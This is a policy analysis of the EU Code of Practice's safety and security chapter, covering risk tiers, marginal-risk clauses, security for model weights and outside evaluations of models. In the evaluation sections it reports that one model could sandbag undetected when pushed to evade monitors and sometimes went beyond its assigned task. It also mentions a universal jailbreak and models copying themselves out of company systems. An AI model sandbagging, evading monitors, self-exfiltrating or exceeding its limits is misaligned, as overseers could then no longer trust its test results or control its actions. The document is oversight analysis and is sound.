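The AI Office could reasonably ask whether tiers like these are measurable. Phrases such as "reasonably well-defended" don't correspond to any particular test score, so a company has to combine many results with expert judgement to decide whether a model qualifies. The tiers can still be useful, and a precise score on a bad test would be worse. But two honest teams could look at the same results and disagree about which tier the model had reached, as well as about where the tiers should be.

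Outsiders can't easily compare the two companies' cyber tiers, because Anthropic's voluntary policy has none.

### When a competitor has released a dangerous model

Some company frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which let the company relax its safeguards when a competitor's model already poses the same risk. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the situation had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would remain more protective than the other developer. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a similar footnote.

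Suppose the annual chance of a devastating cyberattack is 1%, and a careless developer releases a model that raises it to 5%. A second company has an equally capable model. Releasing it without safeguards would have added four percentage points if the first model had not been released, but now it might add only half a point, because most attackers already have what they need. The company could argue that half a point is acceptable even though four would not have been.

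This argument has two weaknesses. First, the answer depends on the competitor's model staying available. If its developer withdraws it or adds safeguards, attackers will move to the second company's model, which will then be responsible for most of the four points. A signatory that relied on a marginal-risk clause should list the competitor's withdrawal among the conditions that would invalidate its justification under Measure 7.2. The signatory would also need to be able to restore its own safeguards quickly, which is impossible if people have downloaded the model.

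The second is that, as with the pause pledges, every company can make the same calculation. After five or six careless releases, no company has a reason to be the first to restore protection. The Future of Life Institute reported that some of the weakened pause pledges depended on what competitors did, and reviewers for its index complained of a "moving goalpost".

Commitment 4 requires that the systemic risks "stemming from the model" be acceptable, and it doesn't mention competitors. A marginal-risk clause is compatible with this requirement only if the quoted phrase means the risks the model adds in a world where a competitor's model exists. On the more natural reading, a model that could help criminals attack hospitals poses that risk even if another model could help them too.

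The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of the taskforce it runs for them. According to Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, a newsletter of the trade association techUK, the AI Office's position is that a company could rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and subject to "appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards". CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives much the same account. Digital Magazin, a German publication that dates the AI Office's report to 3 August, also reports that companies must document which competing model they are using as a reference, and that the AI Office may reject their evidence but hasn't yet settled on a method for judging it. The other two accounts don't mention these details, so they may be the magazine's own interpretation.

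Maiziere thinks the qualification narrows the clauses considerably. It does put the burden of proof on the company, which can't lower its safeguards just by pointing to a competitor. But the AI Office also accepted that a signatory may sometimes use such a clause, which the text of Commitment 4 doesn't clearly allow. How often signatories can do so now depends largely on the meaning of "exceptional". Leading developers release new models every few weeks, and at least one of them will usually look less careful than the others. If one less careful competitor were enough to count as exceptional, the exception would apply most of the time.

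### Whether a regulator should set the threshold

In some industries, the regulator decides how much risk is acceptable. Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States expect the designers of large aircraft to show that a failure likely to destroy the plane will happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer chooses the design and does the calculations to show that it meets this limit.

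One argument for doing the same with AI is that companies have a commercial interest in a generous limit. A less discussed one is that no single company can judge the total risk from all companies' models. Suppose each of ten providers accepts a 1 in 10,000 annual chance that its model will enable an attack that kills thousands of people. Each might think it was being very careful, but together they would impose a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 2% over two decades. Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to consider the overall risk from its own model, but not the combined risk from every provider's models. Only a body that supervises all the providers could set individual limits based on the total risk.

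A common threshold would also make Provider A and Provider B comparable. It would remove much of the incentive for marginal-risk clauses, because a company would have less reason to fear that a more lenient competitor would overtake it, at least within the EU.

The reply is that nobody yet knows enough to choose the number. Aviation regulators have decades of failure data and components that engineers can test thousands of times. AI developers have very few relevant incidents to learn from, and they can't say with any confidence whether a model that breaks into 40% of simulated networks creates a 0.1% or a 10% annual chance of a major attack. Whether a company met a legal limit on that probability would therefore depend mostly on how optimistic its assumptions were. A limit on test scores would be easier to enforce, but developers could train their models to do badly on the test, and a better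 test might replace it within a year.

This is a strong objection to setting a single number but a weaker defence of the present arrangement, because the companies set their own limits despite having the same gaps in their knowledge. If there isn't enough evidence to show that 25% is the right place for a cyber tier, there isn't enough to show that 50% is right either. The chapter's recitals refer to the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet assess completely, and that principle hardly supports leaving the choice to companies that profit from a higher limit.

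Some options fall between a fixed number and complete discretion. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, which would make those choices visible without dictating them. This would help with comparison, although a company could disclose a very lax tier and keep it. A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu recommends reviewing the safety chapter on a regular schedule, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office in between. Regular reviews would let the drafters add thresholds for particular risks once the evidence was good enough, and companies would know when new thresholds might come.

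The AI Office could probably start sooner by describing a minimum tier in words. It might state in guidance that a model able to break into well-defended networks without human help has reached a tier that requires more than refusal training, whatever the provider calls that tier. Signatories have already agreed in a recital to interpret the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. A company could still set a stricter tier or dispute whether its model met the description, but it could no longer avoid the requirement by placing its first tier just above its latest test result.

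## Security measures for model weights

Filters and refusal training protect against misuse by a model's users, but they do little against someone who steals the model. The chapter is much more specific about security than about safety. Appendix 4 names 25 security measures that a signatory must adopt or replace with equally effective ones, whereas Measure 5.1 lists safety mitigations only as examples.

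### What a thief gains

A model's weights, which the chapter calls parameters, are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

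Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model as freely as if the provider had made it downloadable, and the provider can't recall the copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. The largest models take up terabytes, so copying one takes time and creates unusual network traffic. If a provider limited outbound data from its servers to one megabyte per second, extracting two terabytes would take about 23 days.

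### The Security Goal

Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* requires signatories to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough to make the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. This duty lasts until they publish or securely delete the weights.

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal by specifying which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects. The goal must also take account of how capable the signatory's models are and will become.

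The glossary defines the first group in unusual detail, as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They start with major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies, senior managers, and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The glossary gives no budget or skill level for insiders.

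The Code's description of outside attackers closely matches one of five categories that RAND defined in 2024. RAND pairs each category with a security level that should withstand it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting the techniques behind AI models, reprints all five categories.

| RAND level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures RAND adds |
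|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor authentication, 128-bit encryption |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 256-bit encryption in storage, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A few central storage locations, software interfaces that make copying difficult |
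| SL4 | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The minimum Security Goal therefore corresponds roughly to SL3. This is probably somewhat beyond what many companies had achieved when RAND's levels came into use. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but stressed that no company states its level publicly.

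The goal must also cover governments only if the provider expects them to attack. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 operations a year at the SL4 level. A company with one of the world's most advanced models would struggle to argue that it didn't expect to be a target. But the chapter doesn't specify how capable a state attacker the company must plan for, and RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

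### The 25 pairs in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 has five groups of measures:

- General security (four measures) includes multi-factor authentication, a guest network separate from the work network, and regular software updates.
- Protection of unreleased weights (six measures) includes a registry of every device that stores them, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and restricted physical access to data centres.
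- Protection of the interfaces to the weights (four measures) includes authorising only the people and software that need access, and checking those authorisations at least every six months.
- Protection against insiders (four measures) includes background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to the weights, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out.
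- Security assurance (seven measures) includes red-teaming, periodic tests of employees' integrity, and tools that detect intrusions on all networks and devices.

Each measure comes with an objective. For example, the device registry is meant to ensure accountability over every copy of the weights, and the background checks are meant to protect the weights from people who seek a job at the company to steal them.

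Under Measure 6.2, a signatory that departs from a listed measure must implement an alternative that achieves the same objective. These compulsory objectives are the closest thing in the chapter to outcome standards, although most have no measurable threshold.

The numbers in these measures are therefore replaceable too. For example, a provider could check its access authorisations continuously with software instead of every six months, as long as it still prevented unnecessary access.

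Some objectives leave less room for alternative measures than others. A company can reduce the risk of malware from USB sticks in many ways, such as disabling the ports. But the objective of staff training is awareness of insider threats, which is hard to achieve without some form of training.

The 25 measures are also a minimum. Measure 6.2 requires appropriate mitigations to meet the Security Goal, "including" those in Appendix 4, so a signatory that implements the whole list may still have to do more. For instance, the appendix has no specific measure for checking the security of suppliers, though RAND treats attacks through suppliers as one of nine main routes to the weights. A signatory that found a weakness in a supplier's software would have to address it if an attacker covered by its Security Goal could exploit it.

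### A provider without confidential computing

Companies routinely encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt them in memory to run the model. Anyone who controls the server may then be able to copy them. Confidential computing keeps the weights in a protected area of the hardware that even the server's administrator can't read. The hardware can also produce cryptographic proof that the area is running the approved software.

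Appendix 4.2 lists this technology as the way to prevent unauthorised access to weights during use. A provider might run its model on chips that don't support it and need 18 months to replace them.

The provider could put the model on dedicated servers that run nothing else, require two people to approve any administrator's login, and disable the tools that let administrators copy a server's memory. At SL3, RAND recommends dedicated machines and approval by several people. The provider would need to show that all its controls together protect the weights in memory. Its locked data centre and restricted interfaces could support that argument but would not be enough alone, because Appendix 4 already requires them for other objectives.

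In its Model Report, under Measure 7.3, the provider would have to:

- describe its Security Goal and all its security mitigations
- explain how the mitigations meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's report
- justify how the substitute prevents unauthorised access to the weights during use

A serious justification would cover each person who might read the memory, such as a hacker who had taken over a server, a dishonest administrator or a data-centre technician. It would identify the control that stops each of them and give evidence that it works. For example, the provider might report that a red team given one administrator's credentials for a month failed to extract the weights. The provider should also acknowledge that two administrators working together could defeat the approval rule, and explain how it would detect them.

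A provider that doesn't use confidential computing has to show in the Model Report that its alternative works. It doesn't have to prove that it was unable to use confidential computing, although Measure 6.2 mentions a company's organisation and digital infrastructure as possible reasons for using an alternative.

Whether strict controls on administrators can replace confidential computing depends partly on the provider's Security Goal. RAND included confidential computing only at SL4, and judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production use. A provider that plans only for the minimum set of attackers can reasonably argue that the controls are enough. This would be harder to argue for a provider that expects state attackers, who may be able to exploit unknown flaws in the server's operating system.

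### How this differs from Ofcom's rule

Ofcom also lets companies replace a recommended measure, but the consequences of doing so are different.

| Question | Appendix 4 | Ofcom's codes |
|---|---|---|
| What must the alternative achieve? | The objective of the measure it replaces | The provider's legal duty |
| Where does the provider justify it? | In the Model Report it gives the AI Office | In a written record it keeps |
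| Must it consider users' speech and privacy? | Measure 6.2 doesn't require this | Yes, and it must record how |
| What does a provider gain by following the list? | Evidence of compliance, but no presumption | The law treats it as complying with the relevant duty |
| What if the list doesn't cover a known risk? | It must still meet its Security Goal | The protection still applies |

Signatories to the EU's Code can probably depart from its security measures more easily than services can depart from Ofcom's, although both allow alternatives. A service that chooses its own method loses Ofcom's safe harbour for the duty concerned. The EU's Code gives signatories no such protection, so the main burden of departing from Appendix 4 is having to write a justification that the AI Office may reject.

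In another respect the EU's test is stricter. A service that departs from Ofcom's codes can argue that its system as a whole meets its duty, while a signatory that departs from the EU code must match each objective the change affects. A company with excellent encryption must still deal with insider threats. RAND's findings support this approach, because a thief needs only one route to the weights, so extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another.

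A provider can use an alternative without the AI Office's prior approval. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. Its first formal requests for information covered security, among other subjects. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

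### Qualifiers, staging and the exemption

Five of the 25 listed measures apply only "as appropriate": encryption in storage and transit, confidential computing, outside security reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties. The provider in the example might argue that confidential computing wasn't appropriate for its chips, and that leaving it out was therefore not a departure from the list. This argument would help little, because the provider would still have to achieve the objective. High cost alone would also be a weak justification, because the glossary ties "appropriate" to managing systemic risk.

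The qualifier has more effect on outside reviews. The related objective applies only if the company's internal expertise is inadequate, and the company makes the initial judgement. A company that considers its expertise adequate could therefore plan for SL3 attackers without the outside review and penetration testing that RAND recommends from SL2 upwards.

Measure 6.2 also lets providers introduce the required protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. A half-trained model that can barely write working code may not need the same protection as the finished one. But some protections require new hardware or changes to data centres, which can take years, so a provider that waited until the model needed them to start work would be too late.

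A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A criminal has little reason to steal a model if a better one is free. Like the marginal-risk clauses in company frameworks, the exemption lets one developer's decision reduce what others have to do. It is easier to defend than those clauses, though, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

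The Code does not specify how to compare capabilities. A provider's model might be worse than an open model at chemistry and general knowledge but better at hacking. Its capabilities aren't clearly inferior, and a thief might want it for its hacking ability, so the sensible reading is that it isn't exempt. Even an exempt provider must still ensure adequate cybersecurity under Article 55, although it could cite the open model as a reason why modest protection is adequate.

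| Provision | Grade | What the signatory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cover non-state outside attackers and insiders in the Security Goal (Measure 6.1) | Fixed requirement | How strong an insider to plan for |
| Cover other expected attackers (Measure 6.1) | Required process | Which ones it expects |
| Implement enough security to meet the goal (Measure 6.2) | Required process | What to add to the list |
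| Achieve the 25 objectives (Appendix 4) | Fixed requirement | How to achieve them |
| The 25 listed measures, including their numbers (Appendix 4) | Replaceable measure | Whether to use an alternative, and how far to apply the five qualified measures |
| Techniques introduced by "such as", including output rate limiting (Appendix 4) | Example | Whether to use them |
| Justify each alternative (Measure 7.3) | Fixed requirement | What evidence to offer |

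Staging and the exemption fall outside the four grades because they are permissions. They affect when the requirements apply and to which models.

### The objection to a detailed list

Industry criticised this approach while experts were still drafting the Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called the rules for protecting stored weights "overly prescriptive". It proposed measures based on risk and outcomes that would distinguish more sensitive assets from less sensitive ones. It also recommended that the Code defer where possible to technical standards such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

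The final text goes some way towards this, because it pairs every measure with an objective and allows alternatives. Under a recital, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards on the same subjects. But part of the objection still applies. Appendix 4.2 mentions storing encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip built into a computer. Many cloud operators keep their keys in separate hardware security modules, which can be at least as secure. A provider that did so might have to justify in writing a system that was no worse than the listed one.

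RAND notes that a rigid security framework can lead a company to focus on a checklist instead of its own weaknesses, but that a company can follow a very flexible one and remain insecure. General cybersecurity frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. RAND considers this reasonable when a company is mainly protecting its own money, but sees a problem when a breach could harm society, because companies can disagree widely about how much security is enough.

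RAND's levels are closer to the prescriptive approach, although it presents them as information for security teams, not a compliance standard. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. They argued heatedly about limiting the rate at which data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some thought this was extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

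This pattern suggests that a detailed list is justified for uncontroversial measures such as multi-factor authentication, software updates and strong encryption, which a company probably has no good reason to lack. Naming them adds very little work for careful providers and gives the AI Office something it can check. The case is weaker for newer techniques whose value depends on a company's hardware and working methods. The drafters mostly reflected this difference by mentioning output rate limiting only as an example and qualifying confidential computing with "as appropriate".

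## Model evaluations and outside evaluators

A provider can't tell which risk tier its model has reached, or whether its safeguards work, without testing the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some of these model evaluations measure what the model can do, such as finding flaws in software, while others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things it wasn't asked to do.

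The chapter sets a high standard for the quality of evaluations but lets each signatory choose the tests. It also requires independent outsiders to test the model, with two exceptions.

### A standard for tests, but no list of tests

Measure 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art evaluations for each systemic risk. Some of the testing must be open-ended, meaning that testers explore the model without a fixed list of questions to look for unexpected behaviour. The measure lists examples of suitable methods, including benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Signatories can choose any of these or use something else.

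Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. If a model solves half of 20 hacking tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could easily be anywhere between 30% and 70%. With 500 tasks, the range narrows to about 46–54%.
- External validity means that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
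- Reproducibility means that other researchers could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The glossary suggests ways to demonstrate each quality, but only as examples. They include keeping test questions out of the training data and repeating the test under different conditions.

External validity is the hardest of the three to achieve. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of the Code's vice-chairs, said that people did not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Campos expects the problem to grow as models get better at recognising tests. A signatory that promised to "ensure" external validity in the strict sense would therefore be promising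 more than current methods can deliver. The sensible reading is that it must document how its test differs from the real world and avoid overstating the result.

Because signatories choose their own tests, the AI Office can't easily compare their scores. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that evaluation requirements need to be clear enough for a regulator in one country to interpret an evaluator's results from another. The AI Office has started working on this for cyber offence, one of the four specified risks. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reported in November 2026 that the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory would develop evaluation tools for this risk. If the AI Office ran the same cyber tests on every model, it could question a company whose model looked harmless only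 on the company's own test.

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples may show that a model failed a task because the software crashed, though five are too few to establish a success rate.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

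A model may do badly on a test because the testers didn't try hard enough. For example, a model that solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks in an ordinary chat window might solve 55% with better tools, more computing time and some extra training to stop it refusing. If the company's cyber risk tier starts at 50%, whether the company releases the model depends on which result it uses.

Appendix 3.2 calls this work elicitation and requires at least state-of-the-art techniques. The company must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in its own risk scenarios, and the tools and software with which people are likely to use the model. Because the company writes the scenarios, it has some influence over how rigorous its testing must be. If its scenarios contain only amateurs, testers have fewer abilities to match, although the state-of-the-art requirement still applies.

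The techniques must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI hadn't found that Astra did this without being pushed. But a low score from such a model is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from an older one, and a provider should probably allow for this in its safety margin.

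Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test it, including against people who try to defeat it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. OpenAI may still have satisfied Appendix 3.3, which doesn't require the people who found a weakness to check the fix.

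Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to have technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Its "indicative" qualifications include a PhD or three years of relevant work. Teams must also have adequate computing power, staff, information and access to the model. Where appropriate, this access includes the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of the time allowed for the whole evaluation, from designing the tests to analysing the results.

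### When outsiders must test the model

The AI Act lets providers test their models internally or through outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires both. AI Frontiers counted this among the Code's main advances, because companies had largely judged their own safety.

An evaluator is "independent external" only if it does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or in its management, and the signatory does not control its conclusions. It must also have significant expertise in the particular risk, experience of evaluating models, and proper information security. The duty to use such evaluators applies to each systemic risk, so a biosecurity group's tests don't satisfy it for manipulation. The signatory must give these evaluators the same kinds of resources as its own teams, and it may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

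A signatory can do without outside evaluators for a given risk in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk.
- The signatory searched early, promptly notified the evaluators it identified and still failed to appoint a qualified one. A public call open for 20 business days is an example of such a search, not a required minimum.

A company that goes without outside evaluators because it couldn't find qualified ones must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For example, it might have to increase its safety margin from five points to eight. The chapter doesn't specify how much to add.

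### Testing whether a model is "similarly safe"

Under Appendix 2, a reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have passed the full risk assessment, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model well, which is presumed if it developed the model itself. For another company's model, it would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights, so a competitor's closed model won't normally qualify. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

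The new model must then meet three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. And the company must know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

For example, a company might fully assess a large model in January and want to release a smaller, cheaper one in June. It runs two benchmarks for cyber offence and two for biological risk, with these invented results:

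| Benchmark | Large reference model | Small new model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 64% | 58% |
| Writing exploits | 41% | 41.3% |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 52% | 47% |
| Planning laboratory work | 38% | 45% |

On cyber offence, the small model is weaker on one benchmark and practically level on the other. If the exploit benchmark has 1,000 tasks, the gap is three tasks, which could easily be chance. The company can probably skip outside evaluation of this risk if the other two conditions hold. But Appendix 2 requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, so the company should explain why a nearly equal score is sufficient.

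On biological risk, the small model scores seven points higher at planning laboratory work. Its lower virology score doesn't compensate, because all the scores have to pass. Appendix 2 lets the company disregard a "minor increase" that has no material effect on the risk, but a seven-point increase would be hard to dismiss as minor. The company therefore needs outside evaluators for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though not for cyber offence.

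Good scores alone aren't enough. If the company offered the small model for download, anyone could remove its safeguards, and that would create a new scenario even if every score were lower.

A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if researchers discover that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. A company that relied on it then has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. This deadline is binding, but six months is a long time for a model to stay on the market after the reason for exempting it no longer applies.

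Anthropic already makes such comparisons under its own policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had judged very low. Appendix 2 is stricter, because a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates that model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. An earlier Sonnet would therefore be a poor reference model for loss of control, while a more capable Opus model might be suitable.

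### How much time outsiders had in 2026

Public information about outside evaluations is patchy. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing times that companies and evaluators had disclosed. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The list leaves out evaluations of undisclosed length, so the times it includes may not be typical.

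| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | Eight days |

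All of these are shorter than 20 business days. SecureBio's eight days included at most six business days. An evaluator rerunning existing tests may not need a month, and the appendix takes into account how new the method is. But the short periods affected at least one evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a version of Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time.

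For later models, there is more evidence that outside evaluators took part than of how much time they had. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that both AISI and Apollo tested Astra. AISI found that the model sometimes went beyond its task, even when the instructions stated the limits explicitly. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May 2026 AISI was the only public body to have tested Claude Mythos Preview directly, while the European Commission was still discussing access after four or five meetings with Anthropic.

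An evaluator with enough time may still not be fully independent. METR disclosed that its report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams, unlike any other report on its website. A company that controls publication doesn't necessarily control the conclusions, but an evaluator that needs its approval may choose its words more carefully.

### Whether the exceptions empty the duty

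A sceptic could argue that a signatory can usually avoid outside evaluators if it wants to. It chooses the reference model and the benchmarks, and it judges whether any difference is material. The reference model may never have been evaluated by outsiders, because models from before July 2025 qualify without the full assessment. A signatory could also make its search for evaluators fail by offering too little money, too little time or unacceptable confidentiality terms. Few organisations can evaluate these models, so a failed search would be believable.

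The main reply is that the comparison with a reference model saves work where more testing would add little. Campos gives the example of a company that develops large, medium and small models together. If it shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, most of the effort should go into the largest, which is a good use of scarce evaluators. The exception can't easily cover a company's most capable model, because that model will beat any available reference on at least some relevant benchmarks. Models from before July 2025 are now too weak to be useful references for the most advanced ones. A company that uses the exception must also justify in its Model Report how it meets each criterion.

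The failed-search exception is harder to defend, because the company controls the terms it offers. The AI Office could compare those terms with what other signatories offer, and a company's failure to find anyone would look suspicious if its competitors had all found evaluators. But the appendix doesn't expressly require the terms to be reasonable.

The leading companies have had little need for either exception because they have found outside evaluators. The word "adequate" is a more serious weakness. If three working days count as adequate time, a company can fulfil the duty and learn very little. The AI Office's first information requests covered outside evaluations, and it could cite the 20-business-day example and ask why an evaluator got so much less time.

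A company also doesn't have to follow an evaluator's advice, although its Model Report must explain whether and how that advice informed its decision.

### Access after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to keep gathering information about a model once it is on the market. They must take into account 11 example methods, from user feedback and bug bounties to watching public forums for signs of misuse. A signatory that uses the model in its own products must monitor it there. CADE reports that, at a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office explained how analysing people's use of a model can supplement the results of pre-release tests.

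The Measure is more specific about outside researchers. A signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market, that version's chains of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe models are the only exception. The signatory must publish its criteria for choosing applicants, but it can set different criteria for each kind of access. For example, it might admit 40 researchers to the public version and only three to the version with the fewest safeguards.

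Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. For example, a company couldn't sue a researcher or close her account for publishing embarrassing results. To be protected, she must follow the company's disclosure procedure and, among other conditions, must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use her findings as a threat.

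That procedure must not let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. The limit is binding, unlike the two 20-day figures in Appendix 3. A longer delay is allowed only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The company makes that judgement first, and a researcher who disagrees cannot appeal under the Measure.

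Evaluators who test a model under Appendix 3.5 before its release don't get this express protection, so their contracts matter more, as METR's experience with GPT-5 suggests.

| Provision | Grade | What the signatory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing (Measure 3.2) | Required process | Which tests to use |
| Benchmarks, uplift studies and other listed methods (Measure 3.2) | Examples | Whether to use them |
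| Ensure validity and reproducibility (Appendix 3.1) | Required process | How to demonstrate them |
| Match relevant misusers and expected uses (Appendix 3.2) | Required process | Which misusers its scenarios include, and which techniques to use |
| Test the safeguards (Appendix 3.3) | Required process | How thoroughly, given how much it relies on them |
| Give teams adequate time and resources (Appendix 3.4) | Required process, with 20 business days as an example | How much is adequate |
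| Use independent external evaluators (Appendix 3.5) | Fixed requirement, with two exceptions | Whom to appoint and for how long |
| Search before relying on a failure to appoint (Appendix 3.5) | Required process, with a 20-business-day call as an example | How to search and what terms to offer |
| Treat a model as similarly safe (Appendix 2) | Permission, outside the four grades | Which reference model and benchmarks to use |
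| Replace a lost reference model or complete the assessment within six months (Appendix 2) | Fixed requirement | Which of the two to do |
| Monitor the model after release (Measure 3.5) | Required process, with 11 examples to take into account | Which methods to use |
| Give outsiders access to the specified versions (Measure 3.5) | Fixed requirement for the versions, required process for the rest | How many evaluators, and by what criteria |
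| Don't retaliate, or delay publication beyond 30 business days (Measure 3.5) | Fixed requirement | Whether a case is exceptional enough for a longer delay |
| Include five random samples per relevant evaluation (Measure 7.3) | Fixed requirement | Whether to provide more |

### Scoring evaluators and embedding them

The AI Office is now trying to define who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on the subject. Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations that the AI Office selected attended on 15 July. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants were broadly positive but raised some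 concerns and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office warned that its views might change as the field develops.

A scoring system could make it harder for a company to claim that it found no qualified evaluator when several had high scores. It could also clarify how much money an evaluator can take from a company and still be independent. NPR found that outside evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power with the companies they assess. If the AI Office set the standard too high, however, fewer evaluators would be eligible and more companies would be unable to find one.

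On 27 November, the AI Office invited proposals for a second workshop, in January 2027, on embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines these as evaluations in which qualified outsiders get "employee-like access" to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office wants advice on how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see internal-only models and incident records, what they may publish, and on what grounds a company may redact it.

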